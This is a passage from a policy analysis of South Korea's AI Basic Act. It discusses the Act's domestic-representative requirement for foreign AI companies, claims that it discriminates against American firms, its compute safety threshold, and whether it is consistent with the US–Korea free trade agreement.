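| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the company choose its Korean subsidiary? | No | Yes, if it has one |
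| Must the representative deal with users' complaints? | No | Yes |
| Must the company train the representative and check its work? | No | Yes |
| Can the authorities restrict the service if there is no representative? | No | Yes |

A game company without its own subsidiary must choose as its representative a Korean company that it effectively controls. It may use an outside company only if it has neither. The law firm Yoon & Yang, which 문영수 quotes, reads this as a shift from formal appointments to representatives with real responsibility.

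The Assembly voted the day after news that the survey had found no sham representatives, which is odd timing. However, critics were also objecting to real representatives who answered the telephone but could do little about a player's problem, and a survey that only checks whether representatives are real would not detect that.

Lawmakers who want to strengthen the AI Basic Act are most likely to be drawn to the power to restrict a service. It would work against a company with no assets in Korea, whereas a fine cannot. But restricting a chatbot because its owner had failed to send a letter would cut off all its Korean customers, so the power would make sense only as a last resort after repeated warnings.

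### Do foreign companies escape the Act?

The complaint of reverse discrimination also applies readily to AI. Officials can visit a Korean company's office and seize its bank accounts, while a foreign rival may have neither in Korea.

As written, though, the AI Basic Act imposes more obligations on foreign companies. Korean and foreign companies have the same duties on notices, labels and high-impact AI, but only foreign companies have to appoint a representative. Published estimates of training computation also suggest that only foreign developers had models last summer that were large enough for the safety duties.

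The complaint is more convincing about enforcement. If a Korean company and a foreign one both run image generators that leave labels off realistic pictures, the Korean company has to deal with officials, but a foreign company with no office or money in Korea can ignore their letters for a long time.

Public information shows no unequal enforcement so far, and the grace period applies to Korean and foreign companies alike. Unequal enforcement is still a reasonable prediction for 2027. The record consists mainly of missing paperwork and does not show that Google or OpenAI has neglected notices, labels or safety work, which do not depend on having a representative.

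Korean companies have a stronger complaint about how the Act divides duties. A Korean start-up that builds an app on an American model has to give the notices and apply the labels itself, while the American developer only has to try to help with documents. The same rule would apply if the developer were Naver, but because so many of the leading models are American, the work often falls to the Korean company.

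### Does the Act burden American companies unfairly?

American industry groups began objecting before the Act took effect. In its October 2025 comments on the draft decree, CCIA asked the ministry to resolve what it called serious concerns about transparency, impact assessments and how officials decide which AI is high-impact. ITIF argued that computation thresholds, labels and the high-impact category mostly produce paperwork rather than accountability. It also criticised rules that give priority to small and medium-sized companies, because it thinks Korea needs large companies to compete globally.

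Little of this concerns nationality. A preference for small companies helps Samsung no more than it helps Google. CCIA asked for a clearer division between developers and the companies that use their models, and the Federation of Korean Industries made a similar request a year later. The two sides disagree more about who should do the work, since the federation's proposed duty to share information would fall heavily on American developers.

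American views of the Act also vary. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, describes it as flexible and less prescriptive than the EU's law, and says Korea remains attractive because the government combines regulation with support for industry. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심재민, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went further in October 2026, presenting Korea's first year under the Act, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, as a useful example for other countries. AWS was praising a law that the ministry was barely enforcing, however, and it might be less favorable toward one with regular investigations. It also warned that different rules in every country discourage companies from investing in AI.

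Two parts of the Act do fall mainly or entirely on foreign companies. One is the safety threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Asia Business Daily reported that when the ministry announced the threshold in September 2025, it said that no model in Korea or abroad had reached that level and that it had taken the figure from a US national security memorandum. Because the figure came from the US government and is ten times higher than the EU's, it is hard to argue that Korea designed the threshold to target American companies. A Korean company whose model passes the threshold and meets the other criteria will have the same duties.

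The other is the domestic representative. The ministry said in the same announcement that it would measure total sales at the headquarters level, so a large American company meets the first test however little it earns in Korea. Korean companies do not have to pay for a representative, but they already have an address where the ministry can reach them, and the rule is meant to give foreign companies an equivalent.

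The two governments may also disagree about which companies need a representative. The International Trade Administration tells American exporters that the duty is particularly relevant to companies without a local entity, while the Korean ministry thinks a company with a Korean subsidiary can still need one. An American company that followed its own government's guidance could reasonably be surprised by a fine.

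### What the trade agreements allow

The US–Korea free trade agreement, in force since 2012, bars each country from requiring the other's companies to set up a representative office, or to be resident, as a condition for supplying services across the border. It also requires each country to treat the other's service suppliers no less favourably than its own in like circumstances. Both rules have exceptions.

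Article 36 probably complies with the ban on requiring a local office. A Californian company can appoint a Seoul law firm without opening an office. If it appoints no one, the penalty is a fine, and it can still legally continue its service. Cho's subsidiary-first rule should not change this, because it would apply only to companies that have already chosen to set up in Korea.

A power to cut off the service would be harder to defend. If Korea copied that power from the games law, appointing a representative would be much closer to a condition for supplying the service. Korea could still reply that a law firm is not a representative office, but it would lose the other half of its argument, that the appointment is not a condition of supply. The United States could also complain of a much larger commercial harm.

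Korea made a broader commitment in a November 2025 joint fact sheet with the United States, to ensure that its laws and policies on digital services do not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The text gives network usage fees and online platform regulation as examples but does not mention AI. In its 2025 report on foreign trade barriers, the US Trade Representative also criticised Korea's platform proposals and its limits on exporting map data.

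American companies have a stronger case that the Act creates an unnecessary barrier than that it discriminates. Requiring a foreign video service to appoint a representative who may never have anything to do is a small burden, but it is hard to explain why it is necessary. If the agency study led the government to limit the duty to companies whose AI gives the representative some work, Korea would remove the best American objection without weakening its oversight of those companies.

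The trade dispute could worsen once fines begin. Only foreign companies need representatives, so the first fine for not having one will go to a foreign company, and the late filers that the Korean press has named are American. The fine would be only 20 million won, but Washington could treat it as a test of the fact sheet's promise. The ministry could defend the fine more easily if it had sent the same warning, with the same deadline, to every company that clearly meets the criteria, including Chinese ones.
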